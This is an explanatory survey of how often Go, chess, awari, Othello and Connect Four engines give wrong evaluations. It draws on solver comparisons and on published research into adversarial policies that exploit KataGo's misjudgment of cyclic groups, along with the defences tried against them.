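| Positions | Number | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
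| Original problems | 22 | 40.0 | 43.6 | 58.2 | 73.6 |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5 | 40.9 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 98.3 |
| C.11 simplified | 371 | 95.8 | 97.4 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

On the original problems, the strong network found a correct move in about 13 of 22 cases without search and 16 with 100 visits. These positions usually have only one or two winning moves. In the two larger sets, four to ten moves are often correct, and the positions get easier as the regions fill up. The larger sets also have little variety for their size, since 126 positions come from nine games and 371 from parts of a single problem. The 99.7% is therefore a poor measure of how well KataGo plays difficult endgames, and the 73.6% comes from problems designed to be difficult.

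In one of the 371 positions, both networks chose the wrong move at every search size. Black is to move and loses even with the best move, so the mistake changes the score by a point but doesn't change the winner. It would be an error in a dataset of Go scores but not in one of wins and losses.

The solver also showed that KataGo has a subtler weakness in finding the moves with the best incentive. In the simplified C.11 positions with a dominating incentive, the strong network with 100 visits always kept the best result, but only 73.8% of its moves had the best incentive. For the perfect games, the figures were 97.6% and 85.0%. A move with a lower incentive can still win, so most of these choices were not mistakes. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo looks for any win and has not learned the small differences between moves, which decide the game in the original problems.

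### When more search makes the move worse

Husna and Müller then doubled the search budget ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily, but its success rate reached only about 60% on the original and modified problems, roughly the strong network's rate without search. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell.

The fall may be partly chance. In a set of 22, one problem changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, and Husna puts the variation in success rates between runs at 20% to 30%. In a talk on the work of Haque and colleagues that also covers the Go tests, Müller describes the effect of more search as small, inconsistent improvements. Either reading is evidence against expecting a thousand times more search to produce clearly better labels for such positions.

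The modified version of C.11 has four winning moves. At around 1,600 visits, KataGo's estimate for one of them, P9, rose, and it began to choose that move. In larger searches the estimate for P9 fell again, and KataGo switched to C5, which loses. KataGo gave all the candidate moves high chances of winning, and its estimates for winning and losing moves were nearly the same.

The full solution of C.11 is 62 moves long, so even a search of 100,000 visits would reach few finished games. As in the longest chess endings, extra visits mostly add more estimates from the same network to the average. Small biases in those estimates then determine which move ranks first, and the top move can change with the number of visits.

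### Problem C.3

KataGo never solved the original problem C.3, even when Husna and Müller let it search for more than 200,000 visits. Its policy network gave the only winning move, K1, a probability of 10%, and three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%.

The search's ranking of those three moves changed as it ran. J13 started with a high prior but fell as the search evaluated it, while F11 started low and rose. K1 improved for a while and then fell again. Past 25,600 visits, nearly all the new visits went to F11. KataGo's estimate of White's winning chances stayed below 40% for every move (around 30% to 34%, according to Müller's talk), although the correct figure for K1 is 100%.

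As with Kc3 in chess, another move's small lead in the estimates can leave the right move with few visits. If C is 1.5 and F11 leads K1 by two percentage points in estimated winning chances (0.04 on the scale from −1 to 1), K1 would have received only about 1,700 of 200,000 total visits, though the exact number depends on KataGo's settings.

Both common kinds of label would be wrong here, since the move the engine rates best loses and its evaluation favours the losing side. A score label, however, might be off by very little. Go scores on these boards change in whole points, so a half-point win and a half-point loss are only one point apart. An engine that mistakes one for the other gets the win-or-loss label wrong because of a one-point error.

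Husna and Müller trace several errors to long corridors, narrow strips of empty points that one side can enter from an open end. The right move depends on small differences in value between similar moves, and KataGo often ranks a simple capture higher even though it is worth slightly less. In one modified problem, the strong policy network rated a losing move 49 percentage points above the only winning one.

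### Playing the endgame out

KataGo also played whole endgames against the solver. Starting as White from 120 positions in the perfect games, KataGo kept the win in 109, or 90.8%. The solver won all 120 as White. From the simplified C.11 positions, KataGo won every match. The paper gives the search budget as 500 visits, but Husna's thesis and Müller's talk report the same result for 100 visits, so the actual budget is uncertain.

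The match result is lower than KataGo's 98.3% single-move accuracy on the same set because KataGo has to keep finding winning moves. A player who is right 98.3% of the time keeps a win through six moves in about 90% of cases. For the same reason, a label taken from the result of an engine's self-play game can be wrong more often than its individual moves.

These figures are all for a KataGo network from 2022. Training has continued since, and current networks may solve more of the problems.

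### Awari and Othello

In some simpler games, such as awari, a solver or database can check play from the first move. Awari is an African game in which two players move 48 stones around 12 pits and try to capture more than half of them. In *Awari is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) calculated the result of all 889 billion reachable positions by working backwards from the end of the game. The computation took 51 hours on 144 processors and showed that perfect play leads to a draw.

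They then regraded eight games between Marvin and Softwari, the two competitors at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Marvin chose a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, although both could look up exact results once 34 or fewer stones remained. People had expected the two programs to play almost perfectly.

Romein and Bal counted a move as wrong if it led to fewer captures than possible, even if it only turned a large win into a smaller one. Their annotated games contain 60 wrong moves out of 388, and 30 of those changed whether the position was a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play. Counting only those 30 as mistakes lowers the combined error rate from 15% to about 8%, which is still high for programs that experts thought nearly perfect. Marvin won the deciding game despite making 13 wrong moves.

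Some of the errors came from the programs' opening books, one as early as the third move. An opening book is a stored list of moves that its makers believed to be good, so it is rather like a set of engine labels. Experts had also misjudged some openings as draws that turned out to be losses.

These programs are 25 years old and the sample is small, so the percentages do not apply to modern engines. *Awari game score database* (Romein, 2024) makes the exact results freely available, so anyone with a modern awari engine could grade it on far more than eight games.

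The solution of Othello also seems to offer a test of a strong engine. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) used a modified version of Edax, one of the best Othello programs, to prove that perfect play from the start leads to a draw. He first had Edax evaluate nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares for ten seconds each, and longer if the result looked close to a draw. He then selected 2,587 of these positions whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove the draw. All 2,587 predictions were correct.

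Takizawa chose those positions to keep the proof small, and a prediction is easy to get right when one side is far ahead. A perfect record would put the error rate below about 0.12% with 95% confidence only if the positions were a random sample.

Edax did make errors deeper in the game. The proof required exact searches of about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and Takizawa's program first guessed their values using Edax's evaluation function and a two-move search. When a guess was wrong, the program had to add more positions to the proof. Takizawa does not say how many guesses were wrong. He suspects that Edax makes large, systematic errors in positions that rarely arise in real games, because some apparently one-sided positions took a very long time to solve.

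The paper therefore gives no error rate for Edax. Takizawa published the raw results, so someone could compare Edax's guesses with the proved outcomes. But that would measure the accuracy of a very shallow search, and most of the proofs establish only a win, loss or draw rather than the exact score.

### Wrong results as training targets

Solved games can also show how errors get into a neural engine. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style agents from scratch on two such games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below and to the right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses.

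The standard Connect Four agents agreed with the solver on 1,700 of 2,165 moves (78.5%) in 60 full games. On positions reached by random moves, they agreed in 33 of 56 cases (58.9%). Because that sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be between 46% and 72%. The first disagreement usually came within the opening two moves.

Not every disagreement was a mistake. When a move wins at once, the solver scores it as

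(WH + 1 − m) / 2

where W and H are the board's width and height and m is the number of discs already played. An earlier win scores more, and the solver passes these scores back through the game. An agent that chooses a slower win therefore disagrees with the solver, as does one that loses faster than necessary.

In the first 30 moves of one published game, the agents disagreed with the solver eight times. Five of those moves changed the exact result, and the first of the five turned a won game into a lost one. Of the other three, one only delayed a win and two only hastened a loss. If that game were typical, the agents would have made result-changing mistakes on about 13% of moves instead of 21.5%, but one game is very weak evidence.

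Kong and colleagues' study of Chomp avoids this problem because it graded moves only in won positions and accepted any move that kept the win. The standard agents chose a winning move 60.9% of the time on a 9×10 board and 47.4% of the time on a 10×11 board. Small changes to a game can evidently have a large effect on accuracy, since these agents played every winning position correctly in the published games on square boards. On those boards, a player can win simply by leaving two equal arms and then mirroring the opponent's moves.

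These are small research models. Each Connect Four agent trained on 14,000 games and each Chomp agent on 7,000, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. The small models' error rates can't be used to estimate those of KataGo or Leela. The experiment is more useful as evidence about self-play.

Self-play training labels each position with the game's final result, so a lost position is labeled a win if the opponent later makes a mistake and loses. In Connect Four, Kong and colleagues found 814 positions that were lost for the player to move. That player still won from 117 of them (14.4%).

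They present this as evidence of corrupted training targets. However, the number of positions they examined equals the number of moves in the 60 test games, so the count seems to come from those games and not from the training data. The count shows that the finished agents still produced wrong results, which would have become wrong targets if those games had been used for training. The training games probably contained such cases too, since training adds random variation to the moves.

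A target error of this size does not necessarily ruin the value network. If 14.4% of lost positions end in wins and the rest in losses, the average target is −0.71 instead of −1, which still indicates a loss. Errors are more harmful when they are concentrated in one kind of position. If the agents almost never find the refutation in such positions, nearly all the targets will be wrong and the network will learn to evaluate those positions as wins. KataGo's weakness with cyclic groups may have persisted for a similar reason.

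Kong and colleagues tried to fix the training by adding a third loss term that rewards the policy network for giving probability to the solver's best moves. Search and value targets stayed the same. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the new agents made no mistakes in 60 full games, but they chose correct moves in only 29 of 35 positions sampled from outside those games. On the 9×10 board, 34 of 60 games were free of mistakes.

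The gains in Connect Four were smaller. Agreement with the solver rose from 78.5% to 84.9% in full games and from 58.9% to 76.8% on sampled positions, but still no game matched the solver throughout. The share of lost positions that the losing player went on to win rose slightly, from 14.4% to 17.4%. Better policy training had not removed these wrong results, and the method did not correct them in the value targets. Leela's trial instead used tablebases to replace the results themselves.

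Both repairs require exact values for the training positions. Connect Four and Chomp solvers can compute these values on these boards, but no existing solver can do so for most of a full-size game of Go.

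## Opponents trained to exploit a Go engine

Exact solvers cannot check the middle of full-size Go games, so researchers have looked for an engine's mistakes there by training a second program solely to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes such a program, called the adversary, trained against KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it loses to amateurs. It wins because KataGo badly misjudges certain positions that rarely come up in normal play.

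The most important of these involve capture. Stones of one colour that are adjacent along the lines of the board form a connected group. The empty points next to the group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group is captured and comes off the board. The same rule applies to rings of stones, called cyclic groups, so a player who can count liberties can tell when a ring is in danger.

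### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary on games against a fixed victim, KataGo, instead of through self-play. They used only positions where it was the adversary's turn, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

The adversary also needed a different tree search. An ordinary engine predicts the opponent's replies with its own policy network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search follows the PUCT rule on its own turns, but samples the victim's moves from the victim's policy network. This models the victim exactly if it plays without search, but underestimates a victim that searches.

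A more accurate version runs the victim's full search at each of its turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits in that search. Wang and colleagues tested it on five positions in which the less accurate version had lost a winning position against a victim with a million visits. The more accurate version found the right move in all five, in some cases with only 10 simulated victim visits and in one case with 100,000.

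The adversary started from random weights, so it would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore began with an early, weak KataGo network that played without search. Each time the adversary won more than half its games, they moved on to a later network, using eleven networks in all. They then raised the strongest network's search budget in steps from 2 visits to 131,072. The adversary learned even from lost games because, like KataGo, it also trained to predict the ownership of each point.

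The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest victim's, and one evaluation takes about a fiftieth as much computation.

### The pass exploit

The first successful adversary trained against versions of KataGo that played without search, with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games by getting KataGo to pass too early.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Under the computer rules used here, the board is then scored as it stands, and an empty area that borders stones of both colours counts for neither side. The adversary took one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board. KataGo passed as if those stones were already gone, the adversary passed too, and KataGo got no points for most of its territory.

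KataGo lost 247 games in a sample of 250. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. At that point, one more pass would end the game with KataGo losing by an average of 86 points.

The rules do not seem to be at fault, although human players would agree to remove the scattered stones before counting. KataGo had trained under these rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional features for human-style scoring.

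The exploit stops working once KataGo searches with 32 visits or more, so it is mainly a danger for labels that come straight from the network. Wang and colleagues also blocked it with a fixed rule that prevents KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost every game, and the researchers trained a new one against the patched KataGo.

### The cyclic exploit

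The new adversary wins by capturing a large cyclic group. These are its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time:

| Victim's visits per move | Pass rule | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | on | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | on | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | off | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | off | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is already superhuman at 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The opponent played only 50 games against the network with ten million visits, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even the low end is remarkable for such a weak player.

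Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of Wang and colleagues' estimate for KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later raised the estimate for KataGo, which lowers the share to about 10%.

In one published game that illustrates the attack, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small group that looked dead by normal standards, and KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around it. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside. Until move 189 KataGo could still have saved its stones with moves that someone with a few months' experience might find. The simplest defence against such attacks is to capture the small group inside the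 ring, since that group has few liberties.

A novice on the research team beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public server and earned a beginner's rank, around 17 kyu. No single rating scale can describe these results, because KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and beginners beat the adversary.

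Exploitability measures this kind of weakness. For a fixed player π, it is

max_σ u(σ, π) − V

where u(σ, π) is the average result of an opponent σ against π, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and V is the exact value of the game to that opponent. If the opponent plays both colours equally often, V averages out to 0. Nobody can calculate the maximum for Go, but any opponent gives a lower bound. Winning 97.3% of games is an average result of 0.973 − 0.027. On that assumption about colours, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 0.946, where a perfect player has 0 and the worst possible player has 1.

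### Confidence and search

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of a game it goes on to lose. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. According to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate can stay high for many moves after KataGo's position is irreversibly lost.

Many of those confident estimates match the exact value of the position. In the game above, KataGo was winning with perfect play until move 189, so a label of "win" would have been right until then, even though it was a poor forecast against this opponent. The label is wrong from the decisive mistake until the search detects the coming capture. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after the victim's last chance to save the game in 25 games with a modest search budget, and 8.4 moves after it in 25 games with ten million visits.

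More search corrects some of these mistakes. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, picked ten positions in which KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. It preferred a correct move in two of them at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000.

Those positions came from games by an earlier adversary that had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final adversary sets deeper traps. The team took five positions from games this adversary had won against a victim with a million visits, and had KataGo search each position with a billion visits. KataGo still chose a losing move every time, as it did in problem C.3 with far fewer visits.

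### What happens inside the network

To look for the source of the error, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The ring was closed in one position and broken or incomplete in the other, but the liberties, the safety of every group and the best move were the same in both. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently.

The researchers then compared the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The 40-block network stores them in 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. The activations for the two positions were still similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when this network was compared with a later one that had trained on cyclic positions. They showed nothing unusual when the ring was already broken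 in both positions.

These channels clearly respond to rings, but they may not be where the error begins. Other differences between the two networks start to grow around layer 21, and the team studied only a few hand-picked positions. A stronger test would alter the channels directly and check whether the evaluation changes.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested an explanation. In a convolutional network, each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so the network can add up the liberties of a long group as information travels along it. If the group forms a ring, the information can go round more than once, and the network may count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe whatever its real condition. A comment on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* adds that small rings cause no trouble because a few layers can take in the whole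 shape and such rings are extremely common, whereas large rings need a more complicated method and are too rare in the training games for the network to gain much by learning it. Tseng and colleagues attribute this comment to Wu as well.

Wang and colleagues also list weaknesses that Go programmers already knew about and could therefore address. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome can depend on a stone dozens of moves away. Neural engines often misread ladders, so KataGo receives the answer from a separate ladder-reading routine. It also receives liberty counts, because engines sometimes missed the imminent capture of very large groups. Wu added many variations of the Flying Dagger, an especially complicated opening, to the training.

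The paper also includes a position built by hand to defeat Go engines. Black can always win by connecting two groups whenever White threatens to separate them, but a single lapse loses the game. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time, so a label taken from the result of one such game would have a 40% chance of being wrong.

### Transfer to other engines

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman engines built on AlphaZero's design. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). These rates are low because the adversary's search still simulated KataGo's replies, so the other engines repeatedly disrupted its strategy by playing different moves.

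Pelrine did much better after studying the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest bot then available on the KGS server, a KataGo program run by someone else. He won even after giving it nine free moves at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically anyone. He also defeated KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

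Wu, posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalled testing Leela Zero, ELF and, he thought, MiniGo in about 2020 or 2021, when the problem with cyclic groups first came to light. All of them misjudged the positions in the same way. Before the adversary, nobody knew that an opponent could produce such positions reliably. Because the engines share this error, a second engine's agreement with KataGo about a large cyclic group is not good evidence that KataGo is right.

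Wang and colleagues compare the methods of two other teams that attacked AlphaZero-style engines at about the same time. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a private copy of AlphaZero in much the same way. The opponent won 90% of games against the network without search and 65% when the network searched with 800 visits. The copy's strength is uncertain. Wang and colleagues placed it anywhere from the top 300 human players to slightly above the best, depending on the rating comparison.

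Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, changed positions instead of training an opponent. They added two moves that barely affected KataGo's estimate at 800 visits but made it play badly at fewer than 50. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can place the victim's stones has easier ways to win, and that the altered game record includes a poor move by KataGo that it would not have chosen. This objection is fair for a contest between players but matters less for labels, since a dataset may contain poor moves by people or weak programs, and the engine must judge the resulting positions.

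### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions, many of which Wu had selected and edited by hand. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against a new network without search, and none of 400 games when the network used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and its win rate at 4,096 visits rose to 47%.

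Tseng and colleagues continued this contest with later KataGo networks and tried two defences of their own. The table shows how often adversaries trained for each victim won:

| Victim | Type of attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
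| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

All these adversaries started from earlier ones, so they don't show how hard it would be to attack each victim from scratch.

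In the gift exploit, KataGo makes a different kind of mistake. It needlessly offers two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back. But the recapture would recreate an earlier board, which the rules forbid, and the delay brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves. The adversary's win rate with this exploit falls sharply when KataGo searches with more than 1,024 visits.

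In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an earlier adversary for another 293 processor-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the new network. It learned to build a larger, longer ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 1,024.

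For their own first defence, they alternated between training a KataGo network and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, the network played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With at least 16 visits, the network usually learned to beat the adversaries it had already met, but it remained vulnerable to each new one. The nine adversaries' rings differed in size, location and the shape of the stones inside, which hardly matters to a human defender.

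The separate adversary in the table started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings. It found its own cyclic attack with less than 5% of the victim's training compute, but the attack failed at higher search budgets. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took about 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

The other defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained it through self-play until it reached the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits. It lost 78% of games to an adapted adversary at 65,536 visits, and even the original adversary won 2.5% at 512. In one 11×11 position that Black is winning, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average at 512 visits. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered that to 1.7%.

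The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. Their results do not cover the larger networks KataGo began releasing that month, or any network from 2025 or 2026. Judging by the earlier rounds, current networks probably resist the attacks they have trained on but remain vulnerable to some new variation. KataGo now supports transformers, but the 78% win rate gives little reason to expect that changing the architecture alone will solve the problem.

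### Is self-play the cause?

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause because the weakness appeared in both kinds of network. Training an engine only against an equally strong copy of itself does little to encourage strange strategies, so the games may never expose a mistake that both copies share. The transformer's training fits this explanation, since the weakness appeared early and showed no sign of shrinking as the network became stronger.

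The experiment does not isolate the effect of self-play, however. The transformer used KataGo's inputs, outputs and training method, so any of these could contribute, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may lie in deep learning more generally. The transformer also had only 16 layers. They doubt that a few more layers would help, because it fails even on 13×13 boards, but they do not rule out that a much deeper network would do better.

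A lack of examples may explain how the error arose, but it less easily explains why the error persisted through nine rounds of training. The network played 18% of its new games against an adversary and saw a great many rings, but it still did not learn a rule that covered the next variation. A more direct test of this explanation would be to train a similar network against a varied population of opponents and then attack it with the same resources. Tseng and colleagues suggest such methods as possible defences but did not try them.

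### From win rates to label errors

These results show that KataGo can be wrong about who is winning even when its confidence exceeds 99%. Discarding its low-confidence evaluations would not remove such errors, and more search would remove only some of them. But the adversary's 97% win rate does not mean that anywhere near 97% of KataGo's labels are wrong, even in the games KataGo loses.

The published game lasted 298 moves. If KataGo's evaluation were wrong for about six moves, between the decisive mistake and the capture, about 2% of the game's positions would have a wrong label. The share would be higher if the lead changed several times, which can happen because the adversary also makes mistakes.

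Ordinary games contain far fewer such positions. According to a guess in the comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, large rings that are not already safe occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. If one game in a thousand had such a ring and 2% of the positions in those games were mislabelled, these errors would affect 20 labels in a million. A Go dataset the size of ChessBench, with 530 million positions, would then contain about 10,600 of them. They would hardly change an average score, but they would be a serious problem for anyone testing how well a system understands rings. The rate would be higher if the players were trying to exploit KataGo.

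Estimating the real label error rate requires positions drawn at random from the dataset itself. If f is the fraction of positions with a large ring, then

e = f · e_ring + (1 − f) · e_other

where e_ring and e_other are the error rates with and without such a ring. A simple program can measure f by tracing connected stones. For e_ring, strong players could work out the true result in a random sample of ring positions, since people can often read these better than KataGo does. About 400 positions would give the rate to within five percentage points. The sample would have to include rings that KataGo judges correctly, unlike the ten positions Pelrine tested, which all came from games it had lost.

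The remaining term, e_other, covers nearly every position in an ordinary dataset. The adversary's win rate does not estimate it, and exact values for those positions are usually unavailable.

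## Single positions where an engine's verdict was overturned

People can sometimes settle the value of a single middlegame position, but nobody can check a whole dataset of middlegame labels against exact values. A forced mate is the clearest case, since a program can confirm it by checking every defence. In a fortress, where the weaker side shuts the stronger side out, people refute the engine's verdict by arguing that the attacker has no way in, and anyone can test that argument by trying to break through. For some famous Go positions, the best available standard is long analysis by people and specially trained engines, which falls short of proof.

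### Plaskett's puzzle

The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created this chess problem around 1970. The grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to other players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and according to contemporary accounts, only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it.

White first checks with a knight, then sacrifices it, promotes a pawn to a queen and lets Black capture the queen too. White then has a king, a bishop and a pawn against a king, a bishop, two knights and four pawns. But Black's king cannot move, so a bishop check is mate unless Black can block it or capture the bishop.

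*Chess AI* reports that Leela had not found the mate in Plaskett's puzzle after searching 60 million nodes. It had spent 92.5% of them on a different first move, to which its policy network gave a prior of 15.8%, compared with 7.4% for the winning check. Once the researchers played the check, Leela found the rest of the mate. Stockfish 14 was also wrong at depth 30, but it found the solution by depth 37 to 39. *Plaskett's Chess Puzzle Solved in ~15 minutes* (MikeB, 2018) reports that a modified Stockfish had already solved the puzzle in about a quarter of an hour.

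Leela's value estimates favoured the wrong move, as its priors did, which is understandable when the right move leads to such a loss of material. If the estimates for the two moves had been equal, the search would have divided its visits between them roughly two to one, but the wrong move received 92.5%.

Leela has since moved to a different type of network, so the 2021 result may not hold for current versions.

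### How a low prior starves the right move

The PUCT formula shows how these two errors reinforce each other. As with Kc3, the second part of the leading move's score shrinks towards zero, so another move gets a visit only when the second part of its own score makes up for its lower average. If its average is lower by Δ, its number of visits n is about

n ≈ C · P · √N / Δ

where P is its prior and N is the total number of visits. Four times the budget therefore only doubles the attention that the neglected move receives.

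With C at 1.5, a prior of 0.074 and a gap Δ of 0.3, the right first move gets about 2,900 of 60 million visits. If White's second move has the same prior and looks just as bad, it gets about 20 of those, and the third move gets one or two. These estimates are high because they assume that no visits go to Black's other replies. Engines usually raise C during a long search, which increases the numbers, but visits still shrink in the same way at every surprising move in the line.

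If the first move is already played on the board, Leela can spend its full search budget on the rest of the line instead of only 2,900 visits. This is consistent with its success once it was given that move. Stockfish has no priors to overcome, and a higher nominal depth lets it search further along lines that it first cut short.

### Parity and waiting moves

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, use the game of Nim to suggest a more specific source of error. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column shows who is winning. If every count is even, the player to move loses. Heaps of 3 and 2 are 11 and 10 in binary, so the right-hand column has an odd count and the player to move can win by taking one counter from the larger heap. This leaves two equal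 heaps, and the player can then copy each of the opponent's moves in the other heap.

The rule for telling who is winning in Nim is easy to state but hard for a neural network to learn from examples, because the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even (its parity). Covering up a single heap can therefore remove all information about who is winning, whereas a partly covered chess position usually still gives a good idea of who is ahead. In Zhou and Riis's experiments, AlphaZero-style agents could handle fewer than 10 heaps, where the researchers would have expected more than 50.

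Zugzwang and waiting moves, which pass the turn while changing little else, pose related problems in chess. Zhou and Riis built a pawn position that imitates a restricted form of Nim with heaps of 3 and 2. Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning one 20.7%. Its value network judged both correctly, estimating White's winning chances at 18.4% after the first and 90.3% after the second, and the search switched to the winning move within three nodes. The mistake would therefore affect only labels taken directly from the policy network.

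Leela's error persisted through much more search in another of Zhou and Riis's positions, from a game between Stockfish 12 and Leela. White can force mate in five, but Leela did not find the mate after searching more than a million nodes. Zhou and Riis say that alpha-beta search would normally find it almost instantly. The right first move had the second-highest prior, 16.5%, against 35.9% for a check on another square, and the value network rated the two almost equally. Leela probably gave too little search to moves later in the mating line.

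The second position does not obviously involve parity, and the first is artificial. The Nim explanation is well supported for that game, but it is so far only a plausible account of chess engines' familiar difficulty with zugzwang.

Zhou and Riis also distinguish a champion, which gets the best result from the starting position, from an expert, which plays correctly in every legal position. With one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1, a champion needs to memorise only a good first move and a few replies, while an expert has to know whether the number of remaining heaps of 1 is odd or even. Self-play rewards champions, because a strong player can lead the game into positions it handles well. An engine that labels other people's games has no control over which positions arise, so it needs to be closer to an expert.

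### Fortresses

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a fortress from a computer tournament in which Leela held a draw against Stockfish. After searching 11 billion nodes, Stockfish evaluated the position as a 7-pawn advantage for itself. Its evaluation stayed above 3 pawns for more than 100 moves, and the paper equates 3 pawns with a winning chance of over 99%. The paper's own network, without search, gave 92.8% to the only drawing move and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%.

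Stockfish made the same kind of error in April 2025, in a game that The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) annotates. It evaluated its position as essentially a certain win. Leela gave up its queen for a pawn and a closed position in which Stockfish's queen and rooks had no way in. Stockfish manoeuvred for more than 30 moves and then tried a rook sacrifice, but the game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

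Deeper search helps slowly here because each extra ply leads to another position in which one side still has far more material, and the evaluation function scores it accordingly. The forum post *generalisation isn't actually that important* describes Stockfish correcting its evaluation only when its search can reach the draw by the 50-move rule, which can be 100 plies away, or more if the attacker resets the count.

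The post also suggests that the weakness has lasted because fortresses are so rare. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a long series of test games, and detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra code. A well-known error can therefore remain in the engine if fixing it wins hardly any games.

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) studied such positions more systematically. Its Penrose set, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, contains 53 positions, mostly fortresses and blocked positions. In Penrose's best-known position, White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and several pawns. Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind the pawns as long as White captures nothing, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White draws by keeping the king on light squares.

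An engine passed a position if its evaluation came close to the correct result. Stockfish 15 passed 42% of the set with two minutes per position and 57% with twenty. Crystal 4.1, a variant of Stockfish, passed 54% and 58%, so it did nearly as well in two minutes as Stockfish did in twenty. AlphaZero passed 45% with 100 million simulations, which suggests that engines of Leela's design are not generally good at fortresses, though Monroe and Chalmers's example may suggest otherwise.

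Small changes show what misleads the evaluation. With only one of Black's three bishops on the board, a web version of Stockfish recognised Penrose's position as a draw. With two it got the result wrong, although the second bishop is just as useless as the first. (The web version was not running at full strength.)

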